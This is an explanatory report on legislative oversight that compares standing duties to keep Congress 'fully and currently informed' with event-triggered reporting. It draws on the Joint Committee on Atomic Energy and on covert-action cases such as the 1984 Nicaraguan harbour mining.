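# Standing duties to keep a legislature "fully and currently informed" compared with duties to report listed events

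## Two ways to write a duty to inform a legislature

A duty to inform legally requires a government's executive branch to tell the legislature about its work. Such duties matter most where the work is secret, as with spying, nuclear weapons and military operations that a government does not acknowledge. Legislatures have written them in two main ways. The first requires officials to keep a committee informed about a whole field of activity without being asked. American statutes usually use the phrase "fully and currently informed" for this. The second requires a notice each time a listed event occurs. Many laws combine the two, and Congress now faces the choice again over the US government's own use of artificial intelligence.

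Officials seldom need a law to make them report a success. The choice between the two kinds of duty matters for facts they would prefer the legislature not to learn, such as a failed operation, a programme that broke the law, or a cost that members might refuse to fund.

### Why a legislature depends on officials to tell it

Political scientists often describe oversight using two models that McCubbins and Schwartz introduced in 1984. In "police-patrol" oversight, a committee looks for problems itself, while in "fire-alarm" oversight it responds when others report them. The Wilson Center's *Governing in the Absence of Angels* recounts that McCubbins and Schwartz found Congress relied mostly on fire alarms, but that later data from Aberbach pointed to more patrolling, at least in domestic policy. Simon (2013) applies both models to intelligence.

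Alarms work badly in intelligence. A farmer who loses a subsidy knows it and can write to a senator, sue, or call a newspaper, but someone whose telephone an agency taps usually doesn't know. Reporters have no story without a leak, and judges see only the disputes that someone brings to them. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Intelligence Oversight in Congress* (2019) describes a conflict of principle between democracy, which needs a fairly free flow of information, and intelligence agencies, which depend on secrecy, "need-to-know" and compartmentation (dividing secrets so that each person sees only a part).

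Patrols are also limited, because a committee can ask only about what it already suspects. US atomic energy law obliges any agency to hand over nuclear information that the responsible committees request, but a committee has to know what to request. The blog post *intelligence agencies have gone rogue with no oversight* (2014) reprints press reporting in which a senior Senate Intelligence Committee staff member discussed surveillance that the National Security Agency (NSA) conducts on presidential authority alone. The staff member expected the NSA to respond to the committee's questions "if we knew to ask", but not to volunteer such matters routinely. That is one unnamed person's account, though the committee's chairman, Dianne Feinstein, also said that the committee had less information about this kind of collection.

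Congress has tried overseeing intelligence agencies without a duty to inform. It generally trusted the agencies to regulate themselves until the Senate and House created their intelligence committees in 1976 and 1977, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight of Intelligence*. By then, reporters had revealed that the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) had been spying on Americans inside the United States. A duty to inform ought to let Congress learn of such activity before the press does. Congress had taken a different approach to atomic energy as early as 1946, when it gave a new joint committee a statutory right to information. The legal scholars Harold Green and Allen Rosenthal, quoted in the Service's *9/11 Commission Recommendations*, described the problem as overseeing a programme "requiring secrecy, involving highly esoteric technical data at the frontiers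 of scientific knowledge".

### The designs

A **standing duty** is a continuing legal duty to keep a committee informed about a whole field of activity, without being asked and without a list of events to report. Atomic energy law still has a pure example. The U.S. Code's *Information and assistance to Congressional committees* (2020) requires the Secretary of Energy and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to keep the committees that oversee them "fully and currently informed" of their activities, and it doesn't define the duty further. According to *Statutory Procedures Under Which Congress Is To Be Informed* (Cumming, 2006), when Congress borrowed the phrase for intelligence, it meant that the executive must volunteer complete and timely notice, in as much detail as the committees require.

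An **event trigger** is a defined event that requires the executive to notify the legislature, usually by a deadline. For example, the U.S. Code requires the Secretary of Defense to notify the defence committees in writing within 48 hours after a "sensitive military cyber operation".

A **threshold** is a trigger set at a measured level, such as a dollar value or a test score. Arms sales are the standard example. As of late 2025, the U.S. Code's *Reports and certifications to Congress on military exports* required the president to certify to Congress any offer of major defence equipment worth $14 million or more before the offer was made. The threshold was generally $25 million for NATO members and five other allies.

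A **periodic report** is due on a fixed date whether or not anything has happened. The same arms-export section requires one within sixty days of the end of each quarter.

A **combined duty** is a standing duty that also lists certain events that must always be reported. Intelligence law takes this form. The U.S. Code's *Reporting of intelligence activities other than covert actions* requires agency heads to keep the House and Senate intelligence committees informed of all intelligence activities, "including any significant anticipated intelligence activity and any significant intelligence failure".

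### The parts of a duty

Whatever its design, a duty to inform has six parts, and a drafter can strengthen or weaken each of them separately.

| Part | Atomic energy (standing duty) | Military cyber operations (event trigger) | Arms sales (threshold) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must tell | Secretary of Energy; Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Secretary of Defense | President |
| Whom | The House and Senate committees with jurisdiction over each | The defence committees | The Speaker, the House Foreign Affairs Committee and the Senate Foreign Relations chairman |
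| About what | "The activities" of both bodies | Operations against certain foreign targets with a "medium or high" rating on one of several risks | Offers at or above a set dollar value |
| When | "Currently" | Within 48 hours afterwards | Before the offer issues |
| In what form | Unspecified | In writing | A numbered certification with prescribed contents |
| Who judges whether it applies | The officials who owe the duty | The department, through its own risk estimates | Mostly the price |

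Whether a duty to inform gets a fact to the legislature can depend on who must report it. An agency head cannot report what only the White House knows. Cumming notes that this was part of the Senate committee's reasoning in 1991, when Congress extended the intelligence duty from agency heads to the president.

The bottom row probably matters most. In intelligence law, the agencies themselves decide what to report. A 2005 policy for US intelligence agencies, *Reporting of Intelligence Activities to Congress*, let each agency's director decide whether a matter was "significant". The directive now in use, ICD 112, also lets each agency determine which activities are reportable, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community*. The deadline depends on the same judgement. Notice should generally follow within 14 days of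 a "final determination" that a significant activity should be reported (Congressional Research Service, 2019), and the 14 days don't begin until the agency makes that determination.

Executive policy leans towards disclosure on paper. The 2011 version of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *ICD 112* directed agencies to read their obligations with "a presumption of notification". It also described activities that would normally warrant notice. The Federation of American Scientists' *New Intelligence Directive on Congressional Notification* reports that these included activities with a significant risk of exposure, compromise and loss of life. So a standing duty can acquire a list of events in practice, though the executive wrote this list and can rewrite it without a vote.

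### The case for each design

The argument for a standing duty is that drafters cannot list events they have not imagined, and new technical programmes produce many such events. A duty that covers the whole field applies to an unforeseen event on the day it happens, without amendment.

A standing duty is also hard to escape by relabelling. In 1987 Congress required reports on the Pentagon's "special access programs", which restrict information more tightly than ordinary classification does. From October 1991 the U.S. Code also barred the Pentagon from starting one until 30 days after it had notified the defence committees. But the Pentagon ran other restricted programmes under the name "alternative compensatory control measures", which the special-access law did not mention. Congress did not impose separate reports and a 30-day wait on those programmes until December 2016, according to the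 U.S. Code's *Programs managed under alternative compensatory control measures*. Five years later it banned limits on the committees' access to classified programmes within their jurisdiction, including "any other controlled access program". The gap existed whether or not the Pentagon chose the second label to avoid Congress. A standing duty over all secret defence programmes would have covered both kinds from the start.

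Even a standing duty covers only matters within its subject. When David Petraeus resigned as CIA director in November 2012 over an extramarital affair, the intelligence committees had received no notice before the public announcement. The Congressional Research Service's *"Gang of Four" Congressional Intelligence Notifications* points out that the obligation depended on whether the matter counted as an "intelligence activity", and an affair by itself did not. An agency under a standing duty can therefore still avoid reporting a matter by classifying it as something other than an intelligence activity, though not by relabelling it as a different kind of intelligence activity.

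Supporters of triggers worry more about the official's judgement than about the drafter's ignorance. Under a standing duty, someone has to decide whether a matter is important enough to report, and that person may well have approved the operation. A tired official can sincerely conclude that a failure was routine. A good trigger removes that decision by requiring notice whenever the operation takes place.

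A duty to report listed events can also set a deadline. In 2016, according to notes in the U.S. Code, Congress added a 48-hour limit to an existing duty to notify the committees of sensitive military operations. Failure to report a listed event is also easier to prove than failure to keep a legislature "fully" informed. The law on covert action (US government activity meant to influence conditions abroad without its role being apparent or acknowledged) requires the president to authorise each action in a formal determination called a finding, and to report the finding to Congress, normally before the action begins. In its report on the 2008 intelligence authorisation bill, the House Intelligence Committee disclosed that agencies had failed to report a significant covert action. The Federation of American Scientists' *Congress Not Told of Covert Action, Committee Complains* relates that the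 committee called this a violation of the National Security Act of 1947. The agencies replied that the failure was inadvertent. That may have been true, but it was no defence to the charge that the notice had not arrived. If the committee had instead charged that it was less than "fully" informed, the agencies could have argued at length about what "fully" required.

A duty to report listed events still requires some judgement. The cyber duty applies only where the department rates a risk as "medium or high", so the planners of an operation help decide whether Congress hears of it within two days.

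### Rules and standards

Legal theorists know this trade-off as the choice between rules and standards. A speed limit is a rule, while a ban on driving unreasonably fast is a standard. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguishes them by when the law gets its content. Lawmakers supply the content of a rule before anyone acts, while an adjudicator supplies the content of a standard afterwards, when judging what someone did. Rules therefore usually take more resources to create, and standards usually take more to use, both for the person deciding how to act and for the adjudicator judging past conduct. People are more likely to follow a rule when they can easily work out how it applies to what they are about to do. Kaplow also discusses the common concern that rules cover too much or too little.

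Event triggers and thresholds are rules in this sense, and a standing duty is a standard. Congress does the work of drafting a trigger once, while officials have to interpret a standing duty every time something happens. Triggers therefore suit events that are frequent and alike, such as arms sales, and a standing duty suits events that are rare and unlike one another. This reasoning is a sensible starting point and explains why a legislature might reasonably want both.

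Kaplow's framework includes the effort of interpreting a standard, but in secret government work the larger problem is biased interpretation, because the person applying the standard has a reason to keep quiet. The Foreign Policy Research Institute describes beliefs inside the agencies that Congress cannot keep secrets and that members and staff want material to misuse for political purposes. These beliefs make silence feel responsible, and an official who holds them will tend to find, case after case, that a matter falls just short of significant.

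The later stage also breaks down. A speeding driver may leave a wreck for a court to examine, but an official who breaks a duty to inform leaves a committee with nothing to examine. The committee cannot rule on whether an omitted fact was significant until it learns the fact from somebody else. Unless that happens, the agency privately decides what a standing duty requires.

A precise rule has its own weakness against the same official, who can see from it exactly what can go unreported. Someone who would rather not certify a $14 million sale can look for two smaller ones instead. Theory cannot settle how often officials do this, so the answer has to come from the cases.

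### Four ways a fact fails to arrive

A legislature may not learn an unwelcome fact because the duty to inform does not cover it. Before 2016, for example, the reporting duty in the special-access law did not cover the restricted Pentagon programmes.

The duty can also fail because an official decides that a covered fact is unimportant. This risk is characteristic of any duty that depends on a word like "significant", and it is the hardest failure to detect because people outside the agency seldom learn of the decision.

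Information may also arrive late or reach too few people. A president who cites extraordinary circumstances may limit notice of a covert action finding to the party leaders of both chambers and the heads of the intelligence committees, known as the "Gang of Eight". Similarly, the Secretary of Defense may leave details of special access programmes out of a report and give them only to the chairman and ranking minority member of each defence committee. The eight members can do little with what they learn because they may not consult colleagues or staff.

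Finally, officials can tell the whole committee on time but in a form that nobody notices, such as a sentence deep in a long briefing. Congress addressed this for intelligence in 2001 by requiring that reports of significant failures and anticipated activities be in writing and explain why the matter is significant. But the political scientist Amy Zegart attributes many of Congress's oversight problems to its own limited expertise and weak power over intelligence budgets. Better-worded notices would not give members the expertise to understand them.

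**Coverage** is the share of unwelcome facts that fall within the words of a duty. **Compliance** is the share of covered facts that officials report in time and in usable form. A legislature learns only the facts that are both covered and reported. Facts outside the duty reduce coverage, and the other failures described above reduce compliance. Standing duties are meant to give high coverage but risk low compliance, while duties to report listed events are meant to give high compliance but risk low coverage.

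Neither share is easy to measure. In November 2010 the House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence completed an investigation into how agencies notify Congress, as its *Chairman Reyes Statement on Completion of Committee Investigation* (2010) announced. The committee had examined sixteen instances, under three administrations, in which agencies did not give Congress "complete, timely, and accurate information", according to the text of the statement in emptywheel's *CIA Secretly Breaking the Law with Impunity Again* (2010). Nobody knows how many other instances never came to light, or how many facts the agencies reported properly over the same years, so a failure rate can't be calculated from this figure. Individual cases can still show which of the four failures kept a fact from the legislature, and the cases that follow, beginning with atomic energy in 1946, are examined for that purpose.

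## The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, 1946 to 1977

The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (JCAE) oversaw American nuclear weapons and nuclear power for thirty years, and the law required officials to keep it informed without being asked. The JCAE had more power over the agency it oversaw than almost any other congressional committee has had, so a standing duty had an unusually good chance of working there. The duty seems to have worked much of the time, but officials still withheld unwelcome facts, and the committee learned two important ones from a dissenting commissioner and from its own members' trip to military bases.

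### What the law required

In the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, the U.S. Congress moved the bomb programme from the Army to a civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, run by five commissioners. Section 15 set up a joint committee of nine senators and nine representatives to oversee it. Under section 15(b) the Commission had to keep this committee "fully and currently informed with respect to the Commission's activities". (Cumming's 2006 memo places the phrase in section 202 of the 1946 Act, but that number belongs to the Act that replaced it in 1954.)

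The same Act contained modest examples of the other designs. The Commission had to report to Congress every January and July. An event trigger also required it to report on the likely social, economic and international effects of any civilian use it judged had become practical. The Commission could not license that use until Congress had been in session for 90 days after the report. For weapons, Congress relied almost entirely on the standing duty.

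Only the Commission owed that duty. A liaison committee of officers had to keep the Commission "fully informed" of the War and Navy Departments' atomic work, but the two departments had no duty to inform the joint committee, so its members heard about military plans second-hand if at all. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 extended the "fully and currently informed" duty to the Defense Department for "the development, utilization or application of atomic energy". It also required every other agency to provide any atomic energy information the joint committee requested. In a pamphlet about its own work, the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1974) mentioned briefings from the State Department and the CIA under this provision.

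### The powers behind the duty

Commission officials had a good deal to lose by ignoring their duty to inform the joint committee. Every atomic energy bill went to that committee, so a commissioner who angered its members could not turn to a friendlier one, except for the committees that controlled appropriations. When the joint committee's members agreed among themselves, Congress almost always followed them, even when the administration was strongly opposed.

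The committee's senators also held the confirmation hearings for commissioners. Lewis Strauss, who chaired the Commission from 1953 to 1958, insisted on withholding certain information from the committee. He was also President Eisenhower's adviser on atomic energy, and he argued that disclosure would breach the confidence of that role. This let him avoid the duty to keep the committee informed, which applied only to his role as chairman. When Strauss declined another term in 1958, the senators responded by agreeing to confirm John McCone as his successor only after McCone assured them that he shared their view of how to run the agency.

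The committee gained power over the Commission's budget later. The 1946 Act authorised the Commission permanently, so the committee at first had no regular bill it could use to apply pressure. From 1955 it wrote an annual authorisation bill for some of the Commission's programmes, and from 1963 for all of them.

The committee also had enough staff to read what it received, about 20 people when the law limited most committees to ten. Its staff visited laboratories and checked directly on items in the Commission's reports. The Commission sent a classified progress report twice a year and many reports on individual projects, and the two staffs were in contact every day. A large part of the information provided under this open-ended duty therefore arrived routinely, much as it would have under a duty to send periodic reports.

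No other committee had the same access. The law put information about weapons design, the production of nuclear material and its use for power into a special category, "restricted data". The joint committee kept its copies in guarded offices and did not share them. Senator Stuart Symington had served on the Armed Services Committee for eighteen years and also sat on Foreign Relations, yet the military refused to tell his Foreign Relations subcommittee where it kept nuclear weapons overseas. He joined the joint committee in January 1971, reportedly for this reason. He learned only there how many atomic weapons the military had, where they were and how the Pentagon bought them.

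This is some of the best evidence that the duty brought out facts that officials wanted to withhold, because the joint committee had information that the military was refusing to give other senators. But the duty informed only eighteen people, and most of Congress still lacked the information. To get information out of the committee, Symington later sponsored a bill requiring its members to report every year to both chambers on nuclear energy. Congress had passed the bill by December 1974, when the Office of Management and Budget's *Enrolled Bill S. 3802* (1974) summarised it for President Ford.

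### The quiet years

In their 1961 study of the committee, on which the Congressional Research Service draws heavily, Green and Rosenthal called its role from 1947 to 1949 "relatively passive". That role changed markedly late in 1949, when the committee began to push a "willing but cautious" Commission to expand its programmes. From 1955 to 1958 the committee fought the executive openly over policy.

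The wording of Section 15(b) was the same in the committee's passive years and in the vigorous years that followed, so it cannot explain the difference. A change of chairman cannot explain it by itself either, because Senator Brien McMahon, the main author of the 1946 Act, returned as chairman at the start of 1949, most of a year before the committee became more active. The annual authorisation bills began about five years after that shift, too late to explain it.

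The members' interest is a likelier cause. In the early years the committee generally defended the Commission against critics elsewhere in Congress, especially on the House Appropriations Committee. In August 1949 the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb, and within months leading members were pressing for a hydrogen bomb. They now wanted to know what the Commission was doing and why it wasn't doing more. In practice, how much a committee learns under a standing duty depends heavily on how much it demands. That is a weakness when members are satisfied, because they have little reason to ask what is going wrong and the agency has little reason to volunteer it.

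### The safety letter on the Fermi reactor

By 1956 the committee was very dissatisfied. That January the Power Reactor Development Company, a private group led by Walker Cisler, applied for a permit to build a nuclear power plant at Lagoona Beach, Michigan. The plant, which the company named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, was to have a fast breeder reactor, a type designed to make more nuclear fuel than it consumes. *Controlling the Atom* (Mazuzan and Walker 1984), a history written for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, covers the case almost day by day.

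Two months before the application, the core of a small experimental breeder in Idaho had partly melted during a test. The Commission's outside experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, reviewed the Michigan design and wrote to the Commission's general manager on 6 June 1956. They found "insufficient information available at this time to give assurance" that the plant could run at that site without danger to the public. They also doubted that the Commission's research would settle the matter before the company wanted to start operating.

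The Commission did not send this letter to the joint committee. The letter's conclusions came out three weeks later, during a dispute over funding. On 28 June a House appropriations subcommittee criticized Strauss for slow progress on nuclear power. He replied that the company would break ground on 8 August and that he, as the Commission's chairman, would be there, although the Commission had not yet decided whether to grant the permit. The next day another commissioner, Thomas Murray, read the experts' conclusions into the subcommittee's record to show why the Commission needed more research funds. Murray, who often clashed with Strauss, also went to see the joint committee's chairman, Senator Clinton Anderson. Anderson recalled that Murray thought the Commission meant to ignore the warning and grant the permit.

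The joint committee asked for the letter immediately, and Anderson demanded it in writing on 9 July. When four commissioners and their staff discussed the request, Harold Price, who ran the licensing division, argued that such documents "ought to be privileged". The Commission sent the letter on 13 July and asked the committee to treat it as "administratively confidential". The committee returned it the same day. Anderson wrote that the public, particularly people living near reactors, had an overriding interest in knowing about the hazards. The Commission answered that confidentiality had been a request, not a condition. The committee did not reply, and the argument over privilege lapsed. In August the Commission granted the construction permit over Murray's objection.

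The officials' position had some merit. Price had come to read the letter quite differently after talking to the people who wrote it, and he feared that outsiders who saw only the letter would misread it. The letter was a compromise, and one member estimated that he was about 95 percent confident in one of its central judgements while some colleagues were as low as 50 percent. Price also pointed out that the Commission and its advisers usually argued back and forth until both were satisfied, and publishing one round of that argument might make the next round less frank.

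These arguments don't help much with section 15(b), though. Reviewing a reactor application was plainly one of the Commission's activities, so the duty covered the letter and the Commission failed to comply. The commissioners debated whether sending the letter would set a bad precedent, even though the law already required them to keep the committee fully informed. They could debate this because the word "fully" does not settle whether a committee is entitled to advice on a decision that an agency has yet to make.

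The letter might well have stayed inside the agency without Murray. Congress had put five commissioners in charge because it expected a group to make better policy, and this also gave a commissioner who disagreed with the chairman the rank to go to Congress. The joint committee's Democrats were already looking for this kind of fact, because they wanted the government to build reactors itself and Anderson was feuding with Strauss.

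In September 1957 Congress changed the rule through the Price-Anderson Act, mainly a law on insurance for nuclear accidents. The act made the Safeguards Committee a statutory body and required it to report on every application for a power reactor. The reports had to be public except where they contained classified information. Because the application itself triggered the duty to report, no commissioner had to decide whether the joint committee should see the report.

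### American weapons at NATO bases

The 1954 duty on the Defense Department was tested hardest in Europe. In December 1957 the NATO governments decided to set up American-controlled stocks of nuclear weapons for allied forces. US law prohibited anyone from transferring an atomic weapon to another country. At hearings in 1958, defense officials assured the joint committee that the United States would keep custody of the warheads and hold them apart from the allied aircraft and missiles that would carry them. Committee members repeated such assurances to the House and Senate when they defended that year's amendments to the law.

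The practice turned out differently. American warheads went onto Thor missiles that British crews operated, with an American officer holding one launch key and a British officer the other. James Ramey, the joint committee's staff director, complained in a 1960 paper, *The JCAE and The Civilian Control of Atomic Energy*, that nobody officially told the committee about this "two-key" system until it asked. Ramey was hardly neutral, but he gave a specific reason for the silence. The Defense Department's internal procedures provided for reports only on "significant" matters, and only after the department had taken final action, even though the committee's report on the 1954 Act had explained that the duty covered pending matters as well as settled ones.

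Congress had put neither limit in the statute. The department had in effect narrowed a standing duty and made itself the judge of what was significant. According to Ramey, it also kept the two-key system officially secret after newspapers had published photographs of it.

Evidence from elsewhere in the executive branch supports Ramey. A State Department memorandum of February 1961 records that the Defense Department "had never volunteered" details of the custody arrangements even to the diplomats who negotiated the underlying agreements. In the summer of 1960, the State Department sent an official to inspect some bases, but he got no further than Paris because General Lauris Norstad, the American commander in Europe, objected.

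A subcommittee of the joint committee inspected NATO installations in November and December 1960 and found the controls inadequate. According to a 1965 newspaper report, *N.A.T.O. Allies Have Nuclear Warheads*, the American commander in Paris was relying on commercial telephone lines to control warheads assigned to military units in Italy and some other countries. Chet Holifield, who became the joint committee's chairman in 1961, later recalled at one of its closed sessions that the members had been concerned because American custody was only technical.

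The subcommittee gave President Kennedy a top-secret report soon after he took office. It recommended electronic locks, then called "permissive links", that would stop anyone from using a weapon without authorisation. Holifield told the same session of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy that committee consultants had been studying the idea since 1960. Kennedy decided to develop and install the locks, and the administration asked for an extra $23.3 million to do it.

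With better compliance, the committee would have learned about the two-key system sooner, but it is less clear that any notice would have revealed how weak the controls were. The agreements with allied governments didn't describe the controls, and a typical one provided only that custody would be "the responsibility of the United States". The State Department memorandum said it was virtually impossible to judge a particular arrangement "without seeing the actual setup". Quite possibly, nobody in Washington had put together the facts that the members found on their trip. A duty to inform covers what officials know, and officials who would rather not know something can avoid finding out. The joint committee overcame this problem because its members had the standing and the expert help to go and look for themselves.

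The experience did not establish a habit of early notice. *White House Briefing for Joint Committee on Atomic Energy*, a memorandum of May 1962, shows high-ranking officials telling Holifield and the senior members that the president had recently decided to resume sending nuclear weapons to allied NATO forces. Congress had put the duty on the Commission and the Defense Department, not on the president, so the White House could argue that no one had to consult the committee beforehand.

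### Thirty-day waits and their successors

Congress did not rely on the standing duty alone for long. From 1951 the Commission had to lay any proposed exchange of restricted data with another country before the joint committee, and then wait until Congress had been in session for 30 days. Congress kept adding triggers of this kind. The committee's 1974 pamphlet lists those then in force, including these:

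| Proposed action | Waiting period |
|---|---|
| A civil nuclear agreement with another country | 30 days |
| A military nuclear agreement with another country or a defence alliance | 60 days |
| Adding a material to the legal list of nuclear materials | 30 days |
| Guaranteed prices for plutonium from licensed reactors | 45 days |
| Terms for enriching nuclear material for foreign governments and licensees | 45 days |
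| New reactor partnerships with industry that Congress had not already authorised | 45 days |

The waits gave officials a reason to report. Under the standing duty, someone who kept quiet about a plan could carry it out and might never face a question. Under a waiting rule the plan could not lawfully take effect until the committee had seen it, so the officials who most wanted it to happen had to make sure that the notice arrived. The committee could use the interval to object, and for military agreements Congress as a whole could pass a resolution to stop them. (The Supreme Court ruled this kind of veto unconstitutional in 1983.)

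Anderson (1956) wrote to Eisenhower in July of that year to object to the restricted data that would go abroad under foreign agreements. He acknowledged that the negotiators had acted in good faith on the attorney general's advice and that the two sides honestly disagreed about the law. The law required the executive to submit these agreements, but the committee depended on Murray for the Fermi letter, which Anderson was trying to get the Commission to hand over that same month.

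But these waiting periods applied only to proposals, so they would not have brought out other facts, such as an adverse safety opinion or a bad telephone line in Italy. Officials could also argue about what counted as a proposal. Ramey asked whether the "stockpile agreements" that placed weapons with NATO forces were bypassing the 60-day review that Congress had created for military agreements in 1958. In a related dispute, Defense Department lawyers argued that a plan to arm British fighter aircraft with American atomic weapons would involve no "transfer", and that even if it did, the president had the constitutional power to order it. A legal memorandum of January 1960, filed with Ramey's paper, notes that the department had sent the committee its legal opinion but not all the facts about how American custody would continue once the weapons were on British planes.

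The joint committee weakened some of the triggers itself. The law let it waive several of the waiting periods, and it did so many times to speed things up. In September 1957, for instance, it waived the 45-day wait for two proposed reactor partnerships with power companies, which were part of the same programme as the Fermi reactor, according to a committee hearing. The committee still received notice, since it must have seen a proposal to waive the wait, but its members gave up time in which they might have found a problem.

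### A committee that wanted the programme to succeed

Critics of the joint committee argued that it was too close to its subject to be a good watchdog, and plenty of evidence supports them. Green and Rosenthal thought the essence of the committee was its "positive sense of mission", meaning its commitment to developing atomic energy. In its 1974 pamphlet, the committee defined its watchdog role as ensuring "adequate progress" and the wise use of public money, with no mention of safety. It also listed projects it had supported or speeded up, including the hydrogen bomb, nuclear-powered ships and the breeder reactor.

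People also moved between the two institutions. According to Power Magazine, Ramey worked as a lawyer for the Commission, helped negotiate the contract for the first nuclear submarine, and then took the committee's top staff job in 1956. Senator Symington, who had been refused information elsewhere for years, joined the committee in 1971 and was "admittedly shocked" by how closely it worked with the Commission and the Pentagon, and especially disturbed by the influence of Admiral Hyman Rickover, who ran the nuclear navy. In 1976 the campaign group Common Cause called the committee a "huckster for the nuclear power industry".

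The committee did ask about hazards, contrary to the strongest version of the charge. It held public hearings on radioactive fallout in 1957 and 1959. In March 1959 Anderson released a Defense Department finding that fallout from the stratosphere was coming down much faster than the Commission had predicted. One commissioner had had a copy since December 1958, and according to Ramey the department tried to keep the report classified even after its own staff had agreed to release it. The committee also fought for the Fermi letter and sent members to inspect the NATO bases.

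In most of these cases, however, the committee already had a quarrel with the executive. The Fermi letter was useful to Democrats who opposed Strauss's reliance on private companies. Members had promised Congress that the weapons would stay in American custody, and the two-key system could have embarrassed them. They pursued a hazard hardest when doing so also helped them in a dispute with the executive. Safety problems that offered no such advantage, and that might have slowed a programme they believed in, were less likely to get attention, and we cannot know how many there were.

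The objection therefore applies to standing duties in general. Officials learn what a committee wants to hear, and they can satisfy it that it is "fully" informed while telling it little that is unwelcome. The waiting rules had a similar weakness, as the waivers show. The 1957 rule on safety reports depended less on the committee's attitude, because residents, state governments and opponents of nuclear power could also read the reports.

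Such outsiders eventually helped bring the committee down. By the early 1970s, groups worried about reactor safety were attacking the Commission for promoting the industry it regulated, and some of the committee's members had begun to share their doubts. The committee's power had always depended on unity. In 1973 the Commission's new chair, Dixy Lee Ray, reorganised the agency's staff without the committee's consent, and the divided members did not stop her. In 1974 President Ford signed a law abolishing the Commission. Other committees took over parts of the joint committee's jurisdiction, and Congress abolished the joint committee on 5 August 1977.

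The duty remains in atomic energy law, although the committee ended in 1977. In 2004 the Congressional Research Service noted that the House and Senate intelligence committees had held the same right to be kept informed since the 1970s, and asked whether they were failing to use it or whether the words no longer had the same force.

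## Covert action, 1974 to 1991: the Nicaraguan harbour mining and the Iran arms sales

In 1974, while the standing duty to inform the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy was still in force, Congress took a different approach to the CIA's covert actions and required a report when a specified event occurred. It added a standing duty six years later. Two well-known failures followed while both duties applied. In early 1984 the CIA mined Nicaragua's harbours and told the Senate intelligence committee so briefly that many members missed it. In 1986 President Reagan kept a finding on arms sales to Iran from both intelligence committees for ten months. The law covered both the mining and the finding, so the failures were mainly of compliance.

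### From a trigger to a combined duty

The Hughes-Ryan Amendment of 1974 barred the CIA from spending money on a covert operation abroad until the president found the operation important to national security. The president also had to report its "description and scope" to the appropriate committees "in a timely fashion". As many as eight committees received these reports, according to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Intelligence Oversight Act of 1980* (1980). The requirement for a finding had some force because it controlled funding, but the amendment applied only to the CIA, did not define "timely", and set no rule for operations that grew after the president reported them.

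By 1980 Stansfield Turner, who as Director of Central Intelligence ran the CIA and coordinated the other intelligence agencies, wanted fewer committees to receive reports. Senators wanted to hear about operations before they began, which Turner at first resisted. The Intelligence Oversight Act of 1980 gave each side part of what it wanted by cutting the recipients to the two intelligence committees and normally requiring prior notice.

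The Act also extended the "fully and currently informed" duty in atomic energy law to the Director and the other agency heads, for all intelligence activities. As part of this duty, it specified that agencies always had to report illegal activities, significant failures and "any significant anticipated intelligence activity", a category that included every CIA covert operation.

In its report on the bill, the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence said the duty to volunteer information extended to all major policies, directives and activities. It considered an anticipated activity significant if it had policy implications, for example because it was very costly or could affect relations with another country. The committee expected notice when the president signed the finding, "forthwith, without delay".

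The same passage excluded "day-to-day implementation of previously adopted policies or programs". This sensibly spared committees a notice for every payment to an informant, but it also let officials argue that they had no duty to tell the committees whenever an operation they had already reported became more dangerous.

Congress attached two conditions to the duty. Agencies had to comply only as far as was consistent with the constitutional powers of each branch, and with "due regard" for protecting secrets. The executive branch argued that the first condition might let a president withhold prior notice, and the committee did not try to settle the point. William Colby, a former CIA director, told senators that a president might need to do so if, for example, a cable arrived in the small hours with an opportunity of vast importance and needed a reply within three hours. In such cases, the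 Act required the president to inform the committees "in a timely fashion" afterwards and to explain the delay. The committee stated in its report that the two conditions did not apply to this later notice.

### One sentence about the mines

In the early 1980s the CIA supported the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's left-wing Sandinista government. Oversight of the programme worked fairly well at first. Senator Patrick Leahy visited Central America with committee staff in January 1983 and found the programme growing beyond the limits the Senate committee had understood. In May the committee refused to approve more money until the president set out his aims in a new finding. William Casey, now Director of Central Intelligence, brought a draft in August. After members objected that it was too broad, the administration narrowed it. Casey and Secretary of State George Shultz presented the signed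 version on 20 September, and Congress then allowed the programme up to $24 million for the year.

The administration had reported this finding properly, and the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence had helped to shape it. The CIA then made major changes to the programme, including mining harbours, without the notice that the 1980 Act required. In its activity report, *Report of the Select Committee on Intelligence, United States Senate* (1984), the committee complained that it heard about these changes only after the CIA had substantially carried them out.

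In a bulletin to employees, the CIA said it had first briefed the House committee on the harbour mining on 31 January 1984 and the Senate committee on 8 March. Daniel Patrick Moynihan, the Senate committee's vice chairman, denied that the 8 March disclosure was a briefing. He said it was one sentence in a two-hour meeting, "and a singularly obscure sentence at that". Members heard much the same sentence again on 13 March.

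Rob Simmons, the committee's staff director, explained how members missed it. Casey mentioned mines in three harbours while describing the rebels' accomplishments, and he phrased it as if the rebels had laid them alone. The committee had known since 1983 that the rebels were training to lay mines, so this did not sound new. Members also spent most of the meeting on a different dispute, because they had learned the day before that the administration had asked the Senate Appropriations Committee for another $21 million for Nicaragua without coming to them first.

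Casey could mention the mines truthfully and still leave out the unwelcome fact that the CIA had a part in laying them. Moynihan described its part as "American mines from an American ship under American command".

The Senate then debated the $21 million for almost two weeks and approved it on 5 April. Barry Goldwater, the committee's Republican chairman, argued for the programme on the Senate floor without knowing what it involved, and afterwards had to apologise to his colleagues. The committee learned of the American role through its own follow-up questions. On 9 April Goldwater (1984) wrote to Casey that he was "pissed off". Casey gave his first full account the next day, and the Senate voted 84 to 12 that no American money should pay for mining. The House followed by 281 to 111. NZPA-Reuter's *House urges end to mining* noted that the resolution did not bind the White House.

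On 12 April Casey told CIA employees that the agency had "fully met all statutory requirements". Two weeks later he apologised "profoundly" to the committee and agreed that it had not been adequately informed in time. Senator Jake Garn rejected the committee's conclusion. Leahy, who had voted against the mining, said in the broadcast interview *Nicaragua (Mining)* that he felt he had been adequately informed. He had examined the programme on site the year before, and may have known better than others what to listen for.

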